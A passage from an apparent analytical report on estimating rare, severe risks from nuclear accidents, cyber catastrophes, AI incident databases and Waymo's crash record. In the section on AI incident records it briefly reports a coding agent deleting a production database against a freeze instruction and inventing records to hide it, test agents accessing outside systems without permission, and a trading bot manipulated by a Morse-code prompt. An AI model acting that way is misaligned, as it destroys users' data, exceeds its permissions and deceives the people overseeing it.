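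Inferring insurers' beliefs from their prices also requires assumptions. Wood names two: that insurers earned no unusual profit, and that they charged nothing extra for bearing risk. Both are doubtful. The insurers worked through pools that could have kept prices high, and the pools' general manager said that no company would tie up its money for less than $1,000 per million. The last row may therefore reflect a minimum price, in which case the insurers thought such accidents were rarer than 1 in 1,724. They sold no cover above $95 million, so their prices give no usable estimate of how likely the worst accidents were.

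Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the government study of reactor risks. Its summary, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study*, explains that the team had to estimate the risks instead of measuring them. The engineers worked from the parts of the reactor and used event trees to list possible accident sequences, so any sequence they missed makes the final estimate too low.

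The operating record could not have settled the dispute. By early 1979, American plants had run for about 500 reactor-years without a catastrophe. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 167 per reactor-year, which is compatible with both 1 in 400 and 1 in 20,000.

### Whether the two figures measure the same event

The 1 in 20,000 is a frequency of core melt, which happens inside the reactor, while the premiums in Wood's table cover harm to people and property outside the plant. A melted core may release very little radiation, and a small leak may lead to claims without damaging the core. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* treats the insurers' 1 in 400 as a frequency of core damage, but Wood's table has no such figure. It gives rates from 1 in 53 to 1 in 1,724, depending on how much damage counts as serious, so comparing them with the engineers' estimate makes sense only at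 a fixed level of damage.

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 allowed such a comparison. It severely damaged the core, but claims from outside the plant came to only $25 million. For an accident with that much damage, Wood gets these rates:

| | Rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least one in 500 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study | 1 in 33,000 | 1.5% |
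| Insurers' premiums | 1 in 1,061 | 38% |
| Record up to the accident | 1 in 500 | |

The accident was therefore about 25 times as likely under the insurers' rate as under the engineers' rate. Wood concludes that the insurers were wrong by a factor of two and the government by a factor of 66. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed nuclear power, had already multiplied the study's expected damages by about 60.

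This is evidence against the engineers' figure, but it comes from one accident. One event in 500 reactor-years is compatible with any rate from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000. Wood also stopped the count at the accident, when the observed rate was at its highest. This is too little evidence to show that the insurers were accurate to within a factor of two, though the engineers' factor of 66 is hard to explain by bad luck alone.

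### Near misses and the later accident record

The nuclear regulator, the NRC, got more information from the same years of operation by studying precursors, which are faults that could have led to severe core damage but usually did not. Its study took 169 events reported by plants, drew an event tree for each, and estimated the chance that the event would have ended in severe core damage. Dividing the sum of these chances by the reactor-years gives a frequency of severe core damage, even when most of the events ended harmlessly.

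The NRC (1982) estimated a rate of up to 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years, or about one per 220 reactor-years. The major contributors to the estimate were Three Mile Island, a loss of instruments at Rancho Seco in California, and a cable fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama.

A team led by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's safety body, judged the estimate thirty times too high, according to the NRC (1983), which implies a rate of about 1 in 6,700 rather than 1 in 220. Part of the gap arose because the team added reactor-years up to 1982 but no precursors from 1979 to 1982, which lowers the rate even if the plants are no safer. The team also gave plants credit for repairs made after Three Mile Island and other accidents. That is reasonable if the repairs work, but nobody could yet show from the accident record how much they had helped.

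The NRC's 1992 retrospective, *Changes in Probability of Core Damage Accidents*, belongs to the same line of work. It estimates the chance that each precursor would have led to core damage and adds up these chances for each year. Like the earlier work, it depends on event trees, and it models near misses rather than counting meltdowns. It can support the view that the early engineering figure was too low, but it can't prove that the insurers' prices were accurate.

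The worldwide record gives a different verdict. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core-damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. The count depends on whether the three damaged cores at Fukushima in 2011, which had one cause, are one event or three. These are the numbers of events that each estimate would lead us to expect:

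| Rate per reactor-year | Expected events in 10,000–15,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 400 (insurers) | 25–38 |
| 1 in 10,000 (a cautious later engineering figure) | 1–1.5 |
| 1 in 20,000 (Reactor Safety Study) | 0.5–0.75 |
| Actual count | 3–5 |

On this record, the insurers' figure is 5 to 12 times too high, and the government's is 4 to 10 times too low. The insurers' figure looks right for American plants up to 1979 but wrong for the world since then. It may have been good when they used it, because they were pricing American reactors of the 1970s and plants may have become safer after Three Mile Island. An analyst who kept using it for decades would have badly overestimated the number of meltdowns.

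*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) finds that the distribution of damage from nuclear incidents also shifted sharply soon after Three Mile Island, so records from before and after the accident do not form one sample of severities. The power law fitted in the paper has an infinite mean, so estimating an expected loss requires a cap on damage. If no accident can be worse than Fukushima, an assumption the paper describes as conservative, the expected loss is $1.5 billion a year worldwide, with a standard deviation of $8 billion.

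### Using small cyber events to estimate large ones

Cyber insurers have a short record of catastrophes. Henderson and colleagues define a cyber catastrophe as an event that harms more than one organisation and costs the economy at least $1 billion. They start from an earlier list of 24 events of about this size over 30 years, only six of which occurred in the last decade. Because six events are too few to test the shape of the loss distribution's tail, Henderson and colleagues add smaller events with several victims, which they call "cyber kittens".

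Henderson and colleagues used insurance claims from 2020 to 2024, each with a written description of the loss. They used Google's Gemini, a language model, to separate isolated losses from those caused by an event that hit several organisations, and to name each event. They then merged duplicate names and dropped events with only one victim, which left more than 5,000 claims from over 150 events. Four of the events were known catastrophes: the theft of data through the file-transfer program MOVEit, the attacks on the payment firm Change Healthcare and the car-dealer software firm CDK Global, and the faulty security update from CrowdStrike.

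They checked the sorting by reading 300 claims of each kind, and found four errors among the claims linked to shared events and none among the isolated claims. By the rule of three, up to 1% of the isolated claims could still belong to shared events. That could matter for the smallest events, because one missing claim can leave an event with a single victim and remove it from the data.

The analysis measures each event by its number of victims, adjusted for how many claims were available from that year. It doesn't use insured losses because they leave out part of the damage and some claims were still open. The number of victims tracks cost only roughly. Three of the four catastrophes had the most victims of any events, but the fourth, CDK Global, ranked seventh. CrowdStrike, the costliest of the four at $1.7 billion, ranked third.

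If one process produces all the events, as they assume, the small ones reveal the shape of the tail. They test for a power law in three steps:

1. Fit a power law to the numbers of victims and measure the largest gap between the fitted curve and the data.
2. Draw many artificial data sets from the fitted power law, fit a new power law to each, and measure its gap in the same way.
3. Find the share of artificial data sets with a larger gap than the real data. A share above 10% means that a power law is plausible.

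The share was 52%, so the data pass. Henderson and colleagues report a density exponent of 1.74, which corresponds to a tail index α of 0.74. Events with at least ten times a given number of victims are therefore about 5.5 times rarer than events with at least that number. Because the index is below 1, the mean number of victims would be infinite if the power law continued without limit.

On average, a lognormal curve and a power law with a gradual cutoff both fit slightly better than the pure power law, though the difference was too small to count as evidence. Henderson and colleagues kept the pure version because they wanted a worst case. They fitted it to 10,000 resampled versions of the data to estimate how often larger events would occur:

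| Size compared with MOVEit | Average time between events |
|---|---|
| Same size | 4 years |
| 10 times | 28 years |
| 100 times | 206 years |
| 1,000 times | 906 years |

They assume that MOVEit cost $2 billion, so an event 100 times larger would cost $200 billion.

The 206-year figure averages very different fits, and a few with thin tails pull it up. Under the single best fit, an event 100 times larger than MOVEit is about 30 times rarer than one of MOVEit's size. Multiplying 4.2 years, the unrounded figure in the first row, by 30 gives about 127 years. If the best fit is right, an insurer that used 206 years would set aside too little money.

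### What would break the cyber extrapolation

The model does worse against older events than on the goodness-of-fit test. It predicts an event ten times as large as MOVEit about once in 28 years. If MOVEit cost $1 billion, that means about one event of at least $10 billion from 1998 to 2026. The earlier list has nine, which would almost never happen if the predicted rate were correct.

Henderson and colleagues reply that 82% of the losses on the list came between 1998 and 2004. If events are compared with CrowdStrike's $1.7 billion instead, only one since 2005 was ten times larger. This makes the forecast plausible for recent years, but it also means that the process generating the losses changed. A return period of 206 years assumes that it won't change again for a very long time.

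The extrapolation also fails if large events have different causes from small ones. Most small events may come from a flaw in one supplier's software, while a $200 billion event might require an attack by a state or the loss of several cloud providers at once. The claims from 2020 to 2024 include no event of that size, so a good fit to them is little evidence of how often one occurs.

Costs may not grow in proportion to the number of victims. Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that the loss per record falls in larger data breaches. During the NotPetya attack of 2017, firms that heard about it switched off their computers before it could reach them. Both effects would make very large events cheaper or rarer than the model predicts. The number of organisations in the world also limits how many victims there can be. But the cost per victim could rise if a firm's suppliers, customers and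 backup services all failed at once.

Insurers' results provide a separate check on cyber forecasts over short periods. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* compares claims with premiums in 2017, when the NotPetya attack caused $3 billion of insured losses and WannaCry $60 million. American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums that year, below the usual target of 40% to 60%. They had charged enough to cover the attacks, though policy limits and exclusions also reduced what they had to pay.

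Cyber insurers did much worse in 2020 and 2021. Criminals exploited the sudden move to remote work during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the insurers had not priced in that risk. Life insurers, who include pandemics in their models, did fairly well. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes that insurers can price a danger they have recognised, even with little data, but fail badly when they have not thought of it. The evidence for the first claim is weaker than for the second, because an insurer can look competent for many years before a rare loss occurs.

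### How the three records compare

| | Projects | Reactors | Cyber losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 258 transport projects and 5,392 IT projects | 3–5 core-damage events | 4 recent catastrophes and over 150 smaller events |
| Stability | Similar transport overruns for 70 years | Damage sizes shifted after 1979 | Most large losses came before 2005 |
| Quality of records | Budgets and final costs | Well-known accidents, disputed near misses | Claims from insured organisations, with victims counted instead of losses |
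| Check on the forecast | Many finished projects | A handful of accidents | Older catastrophes, with a poor match |

Transport planners had the easiest task because their forecasts can be checked within about a decade, every project has a budget to compare with its cost, and projects that went well leave records too. The method fails mainly when the planner is estimating rare, extreme outcomes or picks projects at the wrong stage.

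More cases would have helped the nuclear insurers only if they came from similar reactors in the same period. The worldwide record is over twenty times as long as the American record that Wood used, but it mixes designs, countries and decades. AI systems change much faster than reactors did. Trout and colleagues expect actuarial models to lag behind AI agents because the length of the tasks that agents can complete doubles about every four months.

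The retailer's ten predecessors are closer to the reactor case than to the transport one, so the precursor method is worth considering. Suppose the agent's fraud check stops 40 forged receipts in a year, each from a scheme that could have grown into a loss above $1 million. If analysts judge that each scheme had a 0.5% chance of reaching that size unnoticed, these near misses add up to 0.2 expected losses a year. If the analysts are thirty times too pessimistic, as the nuclear industry claimed the regulator was, the figure is 0.007. Recording near misses would at least give the retailer data long before a large loss occurs.

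## What AI incident records can and cannot show

The retailer can log its own near misses, but it needs public records to learn what happened to other firms' agents. Several organizations keep such records, which document many of the ways AI can cause harm. However, the records are a weak basis for a risk profile because they rarely include the cost of an incident or how much the system was used.

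### How an event gets into a public record

The AI Incident Database depends on people to submit published sources, such as news articles and court filings. According to the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), an editor deciding what to include looks for a specific event that caused or nearly caused harm, and asks whether it would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The editors group all articles about one event under one incident number. They don't rule on whether the allegations are true.

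A near miss qualifies only if something outside the system prevented the harm, such as when a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer. An event usually doesn't count if a built-in safeguard worked as designed. The 40 forged receipts that the retailer's fraud check stopped would probably not qualify, although the nuclear regulator's precursor method depends on such events.

For each incident, editors write a description of about 500 characters and enter the date, the developer, the deployer, the people harmed and the systems involved. The form has no field for the money lost or for how much people used the system. A few titles include the loss, such as the $200,000 in tokens that a trading bot transferred after a user sent it a prompt in Morse code. For most incidents, an analyst would have to search the original articles for a figure.

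The OECD runs a largely automated monitor of AI incidents and hazards. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then label the AI-related events as incidents, hazards or neither. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm, so the monitor's total is not a count of harms. An article that appears more than four days after an event is likely to become a separate entry, so a long court case can be counted several times. The monitor has a severity field, but in one entry about manipulated images, that field contains only the words "AI incident".

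The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds severity scores to the AI Incident Database. A language model reads each incident's reports and rates ten kinds of harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *AI Incident Tracker*). In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) warns that a score for one kind of harm is not equivalent to the same score for another. His spot-checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's.

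Human ratings are not a firm standard either. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated the same ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models matched the experts' final consensus at least as well as the experts had matched each other, but that is a low bar. To estimate the tail, an analyst needs to know whether a harm was serious or catastrophic, and can't reliably tell from these scores.

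Lawsuits and company disclosures are two more sources, and Trout and colleagues use both. After removing duplicates, they found 411 suits in George Washington University's database of AI litigation, including 173 filed over generative or frontier AI from 2023 to 2025. These are allegations, mostly American, and many cases settle privately. Trout and colleagues also cite a count of about 800 AI-related suits by US consumers in 2025 alone. The two counts may define an AI suit differently, but the gap suggests that neither is complete.

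OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on the content they remove, the child abuse material they report and, in Anthropic's case, the accounts it bans. These figures include harms the companies prevented, and rise when a company gets better at detection. They can also jump for administrative reasons. When OpenAI dropped a feature that made shared chats discoverable, it removed the links in bulk, and those removals made up more than 80% of the moderation actions it took on its own initiative in 2024.

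| Record | Size | Size of each harm | Amount of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 1,618 incident numbers by July 2026 | Sometimes in the text | No |
| OECD monitor | About 17,000 incidents and hazards | A label, not an amount | No |
| MIT tracker | 1,600 incidents, all from the AI Incident Database | Scores from 1 to 5 | No |
| Litigation database | 411 suits | Allegations | No |
| Company disclosures | Varies by company and type of action | No | Published separately, if at all |

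### Why the number of entries is a poor guide to frequency

The number of incidents in a database depends on what journalists cover and what editors have time to look for. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added from May to July 2026, at least 15 of which concern Kosovo. Atherton, an editor of the database, had noticed stories about fake election videos there and then searched back through the local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

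Many incidents also enter the database late. At least 47 of the 148 are dated before 2026, and 37 of those are from 2025, so the total for 2025 was still rising seven months after the year ended. Insurers also receive claims late, but they can use the delays in earlier years to estimate how many claims are still to come. This method works less well for a database whose delays depend on an editor's research interests.

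Press attention also changes over time. In the database's analysis of incident journalism, robots were prominent in reports from 2015 to 2018, but coverage of them then declined sharply. The OECD notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention even though their share of all AI news has fallen. A rising incident count could therefore reflect more harm, more AI news, or both.

The types of incident in a database matter as much as the total. TechRound reports that the news site Cybernews counted 346 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, of which 179 involved deepfakes. A scam that uses a celebrity's cloned voice has little in common with a retailer's AI agent paying a wrong refund. Atherton's group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse contains only 11 of the 148 newer incidents, and some of those are attacks by criminals who used AI as a tool. An analyst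 who starts with more than 1,600 incidents may find only a few dozen useful.

### How reporting bias distorts the sizes of losses

Large losses are more likely to make the news than small ones. In an invented example, AI agents cause 10,000 harmful incidents, and the chance that one enters a public database rises in proportion to its cost:

| Loss from one incident | Incidents that happened | Chance of entering the database | Incidents in the database |
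|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 9,000 | 0.1% | 9 |
| $10,000 | 900 | 1% | 9 |
| $100,000 | 90 | 10% | 9 |
| $1 million | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 37 |

Million-dollar losses make up 0.1% of all incidents but 27% of those in the database. The average loss is $3,700 across all incidents, compared with $297,000 in the database. The database also makes incidents look 270 times rarer than they are.

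For million-dollar losses these two errors cancel, because the database contains all ten. They no longer cancel if the retailer combines the database with a better source. Suppose it knows from its own logs to expect eight incidents a year. If it then takes the share of million-dollar losses from the database, it will expect about two such losses a year, when the correct figure is 0.008, or one in 125 years.

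The bias also lowers the estimated tail index. If losses follow a power law with index α, and the chance of recording a loss rises in proportion to the loss raised to the power b, the recorded losses follow a power law with index α − b. With a true α of 1.2 and a chance of recording that grows with the square root of the loss, the estimate would be 0.7, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the mean loss is infinite. An estimate that uses only losses above the size at which nearly every loss becomes public would be sound, but few losses are that large.

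For losses inside companies, public records could instead underrepresent large losses. A customer may post about a wrong refund of $50, while a firm that loses $5 million may settle quietly. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped clients keep damaging information out of court. They also note that agents often produce plausible but wrong work that nobody notices. Without knowing which bias is stronger, the analyst can't tell whether a severity curve from public records overstates or understates large losses. Matching a set of private insurance claims against the public databases would show what share of losses of each size becomes public.

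### The incident-to-usage index

Trout and colleagues tried to measure whether frontier AI is becoming safer for a given amount of use. They wanted a measure like road deaths per mile driven, but no public source gives both incidents and usage for the same systems. They therefore built an incident index and a usage index, each starting at 1 in 2023, and divided the first by the second.

The incident index averages four series: entries in the AI Incident Database that involve generative or frontier AI, lawsuits, OpenAI's disclosures and Anthropic's disclosures. The usage index averages five: monthly users of Google's Gemini, weekly users of ChatGPT, daily ChatGPT messages, tokens (pieces of text) that AI models processed, and companies' spending on access to frontier models. Spending has double weight because the other four series mostly reflect use by consumers.

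From 2023 to 2025, the incident index rose 3.77-fold and the usage index rose 19.26-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by 80.4%.

Trout and colleagues tested this result by removing one series at a time. The final ratio ranged from 11.2% without ChatGPT's weekly users to 30.9% without the AI Incident Database, so it fell steeply in every case. However, these two extremes don't fit the method they describe. Removing one of four positive numbers can raise their average by at most a third. That would take the incident index from 3.77 to 5.03, but they report 5.94. Removing ChatGPT's users could raise the usage index to 23.1 at most, but they report 33.58. The calculation must include a step that they don't explain, perhaps to deal with missing data for 2023.

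Trout and colleagues also removed two series at a time, and the ratio fell in 35 of 36 combinations. It rose sharply in the other one, which dropped the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits and left only the company disclosures. They attribute this rise mainly to the disclosures' missing 2023 data. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the disclosures can't independently confirm the decline.

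None of these tests deals with a bias that affects several series at once. If public sources captured 10% of incidents in 2023 and 2% in 2025, the recorded rate would fall by about as much as the index did, even if the true rate stayed the same. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting to the AI Incident Database is growing as AI failures become less newsworthy. They think the company disclosures are biased in the opposite direction, because better detection inflates the number of recorded incidents.

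The closest match between incidents and usage comes from one company, OpenAI. From 2024 to 2025, its moderation figures rose 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages rose 5.8-fold, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by 12.5%. That is a much smaller decline than the main index's average of 56% a year, though better detection may have hidden part of OpenAI's improvement.

The index has only three annual data points, and Trout and colleagues call their analysis descriptive. They acknowledge that it mixes actual harms, prevented harms and allegations, that consumer products dominate the usage figures, and that it gives no absolute level of risk. So the retailer can't convert the 19.6% figure into its own incident rate.

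The lead author, Cristian Trout, also works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which promotes insurance for AI agents and so has a commercial interest in the findings. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026), some people in the industry consider the company's warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new AI cover. Both of the report's main findings suit the company, because a falling incident rate makes AI look insurable and growing worst cases make insurance look necessary. The report does describe its method in enough detail for outsiders to find problems like those above.

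### How the rate can fall while severity rises

The two findings are compatible. As models make fewer routine mistakes, firms give them more authority, and the mistakes that remain can do more damage. Suppose early agents have 10 incidents per million conversations, and 1 in 10,000 of these costs more than $1 million. Later agents have only 2 per million, but 1 in 500 costs that much. The overall incident rate falls by 80%, but the rate of million-dollar incidents rises from 0.001 to 0.004 per million conversations. If use also grows from 100 million to 2 billion conversations a year, the expected number of million-dollar incidents rises from 0.1 to 8 a year.

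The evidence that incidents are becoming more severe is weaker than the argument that they could. Among other examples, Trout and colleagues cite a lawsuit against Google by Wolf River Electric, a solar company that says Google's AI search feature made false claims about it. Wolf River is seeking at least $110 million, which is a legal demand rather than a measured loss.

The largest loss also rises when there are more incidents. With a tail index of 1, it typically grows in proportion to the number of incidents, so the 3.77-fold rise in the incident index would make it almost four times larger even if individual incidents had become no more dangerous.

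The MIT tracker has a similar limitation. The number of reported incidents with moderate or high scores for several kinds of harm almost doubled from 2023 to 2024, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. This increase alone doesn't show that incidents became more severe. For that, their share of all reported incidents would have to rise while the mix of topics and the chance of an incident being recorded stayed about the same.

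### What a record ending in December 2025 would have implied

In 2026, AI agents that developers were testing gained access to outside organizations' systems without permission. These cases provide a check on incident records, because an analyst at the end of 2025 could have used the whole AI Incident Database to estimate the chance of such an event in 2026.

The database then held about 1,300 incidents, judging by its numbering, which had reached 1,253 in Atherton's roundup for August to October 2025 and 1,361 in the next one, which ran to January 2026. Suppose none of the 1,300 was of this kind. An empirical distribution would assign such an event zero probability. Under the rule of three, the upper limit is 0.23% of incidents, or slightly more than one such event in a year with 500 new incidents. The chance of at least one in those 500 is about 15% with Jeffreys' prior and about 28% with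 a uniform prior.

Those figures would have been a fair warning, but only to an analyst who had already thought of the category. The calculation gives the same answer for any other kind of event that had never happened, including many that did not happen in 2026 either. It also treats incidents as exchangeable, although agents were gaining new abilities, and it does not estimate how many organizations an agent might reach or how much the damage would cost.

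The incident records did contain a related case. In 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's production database despite an instruction to freeze all changes, then invented about 4,000 records to hide the loss. An analyst who chose "agents that exceed their instructions" as the reference class would have had at least one example, while the narrower class "agents that break into other organizations during tests" might have had none. The broad class would have shown that the risk was real but offered little help in estimating its size.

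Two features of the records made this kind of event hard to anticipate. The usage index covers only customers' use, so it does not measure how much testing developers do or how much access they give agents during tests. Under the database's current rule, a test in which an agent tries to escape but is contained as designed would usually not count as a near miss. The most informative precursors could therefore happen many times in a laboratory without entering the public record.

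This check is itself limited because it starts from events already known to have surprised people. A fair test of the records would fix a list of forecasts in advance and score all of them, including forecasts of ordinary incidents, which may be much easier to predict from the records.

Even the basic facts reached the database slowly. Atherton writes that several important agent incidents from late July 2026 missed the cutoff for his roundup, so an analyst who relied on it in August would not have seen them.

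### Which reporting duties would improve the record

Trout and colleagues doubt that voluntary reporting will be enough, because developers have little reason to share near misses that could damage their reputations. A legal duty to report every severe incident would help most with estimating the tail of the distribution. In the invented example above, the database was accurate for million-dollar losses because it contained all of them. If a rule captured every real loss above a fixed amount, analysts could fit the tail without correcting for press coverage, even if most small incidents went unreported.

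The European Union's AI Act comes closest to this. Its Article 73 requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, and providers of general-purpose models also have reporting duties. But the EU has postponed its high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to a July 2026 article in The National Law Review. Article 73 may therefore produce few reports before then. Trout and colleagues add that much of the information will go only to regulators. A refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, so the duty may never add much to the retailer's reference class.

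Cybersecurity laws already cover some AI incidents. American states require firms to notify people of data breaches, the US Securities and Exchange Commission has disclosure rules for cyber incidents, and the EU's NIS2 Directive imposes further duties. If an agent leaks customer data or breaks into another firm's systems, these rules may lead to disclosure. But the notice may not identify an AI agent as the cause, and a wrong refund or bad advice involves no breach to report.

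Trout and colleagues recommend a mandatory disclosure rule for severe AI incidents, modelled on the American rule for cyber incidents. They also want a shared database that records estimated losses, root causes, the underlying model, and whether the incident happened before or after release. The last item would have made the 2026 test incidents easier to separate from failures in ordinary use. Their list doesn't include how much the systems are used, which they hope insurers can learn from the companies that provide the models. Without that information, analysts could count severe incidents but not calculate a rate, except for products such as self-driving cars, whose operators report miles as well as crashes.

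New reporting duties will also make old and new records hard to compare. If a law raises the share of severe incidents that become public from 10% to 80%, the count will rise eightfold even if the systems are no more dangerous. The OECD faced a smaller version of this problem in November 2024, when it changed how it classifies news, and it has been relabelling older events to match. Nobody can relabel incidents that firms never disclosed, so an analyst would have to begin a new series when the duty takes effect.

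## Self-driving cars and medical devices, where use is measured

Companies that run self-driving cars in the United States must report their crashes to a federal regulator. Waymo, a robotaxi company, also publishes how far its cars drive, so an analyst can calculate Waymo's harm per mile, which the incident databases don't allow. Makers of medical devices rarely publish how much people use their products, but most must name an earlier, similar device as an official predecessor.

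### How many miles it takes to measure a death rate

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research institute RAND, worked out how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove themselves. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Their first calculation is the rule of three, with miles in place of agents. To be 95% confident that its death rate is no higher than the human one, a fleet needs this many miles without a death:

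n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Estimating the rate takes much longer than setting a limit on it. After x deaths, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the estimate, so a margin of 20% requires 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock made the same calculations for injuries and crashes:

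| Miles needed to show that | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for humans, with no events at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate is within 20% of the estimate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for humans | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row is for a test that would have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if the cars really were 20% safer. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

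A larger improvement takes far fewer miles to detect. If the cars injure people 80% less often than human drivers do, an exact calculation gives about 8 million miles instead of the 161 million. For deaths, it gives about 580 million miles instead of the 11 billion.

Fleets have also grown. According to Waymo's *Safety Impact*, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, which is almost the minimum in the first row. At the national death rate, that distance would produce about three deaths, so even a record of no deaths would only just be convincing. A single death would raise the minimum to 435 million miles. The national rate is a rough benchmark, because it includes motorcycles, trucks and freeways, while Waymo's comparison covers ordinary cars on city streets.

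### What Waymo's record shows

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, covers 56.7 million miles. The human crash rates come from police reports and state mileage data. Waymo reports that its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, regardless of who was at fault.

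Waymo now makes similar comparisons for all 271.3 million miles. The counts below follow from its published differences and percentages, and the intervals treat the human rates as exactly known:

| Outcome | Crashes expected from human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
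| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The last row groups deaths with serious injuries, and three crashes are far too few to estimate a separate rate for deaths. They provide even less information about crashes that kill several people.

The human figure for injury crashes is adjusted upward because about 32% of them are never reported to police. Without this correction, the estimate for human drivers would be about 696 injury crashes, and Waymo would still show a 74% reduction.

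Waymo has an interest in these results, so an outside check is valuable. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind that people normally report to the police. The comparison covered 50 million Waymo miles and 222 billion human miles from 2021 to 2024, according to CBT News. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) puts the reduction in injury crashes at 81%, which is very close to Waymo's own figure.

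Insurance claims are a third source. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo cars. The study found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers.

The advantage varies between cities, however. Axios reports that Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it had slightly more crashes than human drivers. An analyst who used the Phoenix result to forecast San Francisco would have expected 24% of the human crash rate, but the true figure was 65%. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

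Human crashes are also a poor guide to how severe Waymo's crashes will be. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that a type of crash that falls by more than the total makes up a smaller share of the crashes that remain. In Waymo's figures, intersection crashes make up 39% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers but 8% of Waymo's own, while the share of rear-end crashes rises from 17% to 48%. About 1 in 18 of the human injury crashes is serious or fatal, compared with 1 in 61 of Waymo's. An analyst who combined Waymo's crash rate with the human distribution of severity would therefore overestimate serious harm, perhaps by a factor of three.

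### Whether miles carry over to new software

Waymo's overall rates combine all its driverless miles, so they are averages across software versions, weighted by the miles each version drove. Such an average forecasts the next version's rate well only if versions differ little or the next one is typical of the rest.

For ordinary injuries, the evidence supports pooling data across software versions. Nearly four fifths of Waymo's miles came after the 56.7-million-mile study, but the results have hardly changed. The reduction in injury crashes at intersections is still 96%, and the reduction for pedestrians has gone from 92% to 93%. An earlier study, which *Where ADS Crashes Differ* cites, found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, compared with 82% now. Large differences between the main versions therefore look unlikely, although changes to the software, the cities and the human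 benchmarks could have offset one another, and one bad version with few miles would barely affect the average.

A new version's own record of ordinary injuries can also accumulate quickly. In the four cities with comparable figures, Waymo drove about 92 million miles in the first half of 2026, or 15 million a month. If a new version doubled the rate of injury crashes, about 14 million miles would give an 80% chance of detecting the increase. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, which are 61 times less common, the same test would need more than 800 million miles. At Waymo's current pace that would take over four years, during which the software would change many times.

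For serious harm, then, the analyst has to decide how much credit to give earlier versions. Suppose earlier software drove 250 million miles with three serious crashes, and a new version has driven 20 million miles with none. Starting from a prior that treats all rates as equally likely, the result depends on how much each old mile counts:

| Weight of an old mile | 95% upper limit on serious crashes per million miles |
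|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.03 |

The human rate in Waymo's comparison is 0.21, so the new version has a lower rate than human drivers even if its predecessors' records are ignored. But the estimate of how dangerous it could still be varies by a factor of five, depending on how much weight those records get.

A weight of 1 assumes that the update made no difference to serious crashes, while a weight of 0 ignores what the versions share, such as sensors, maps and most of the code. A weight near 1 is reasonable if the update changed the passenger display, but not if it introduced a new system for predicting what pedestrians will do. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* applies the credibility method to a related problem, pricing insurance when self-driving cars move into new operating conditions.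 The two problems can arise together, since a company may release new software just as it enters a new city.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

In San Francisco on October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then classified the crash as a side impact and steered the car towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

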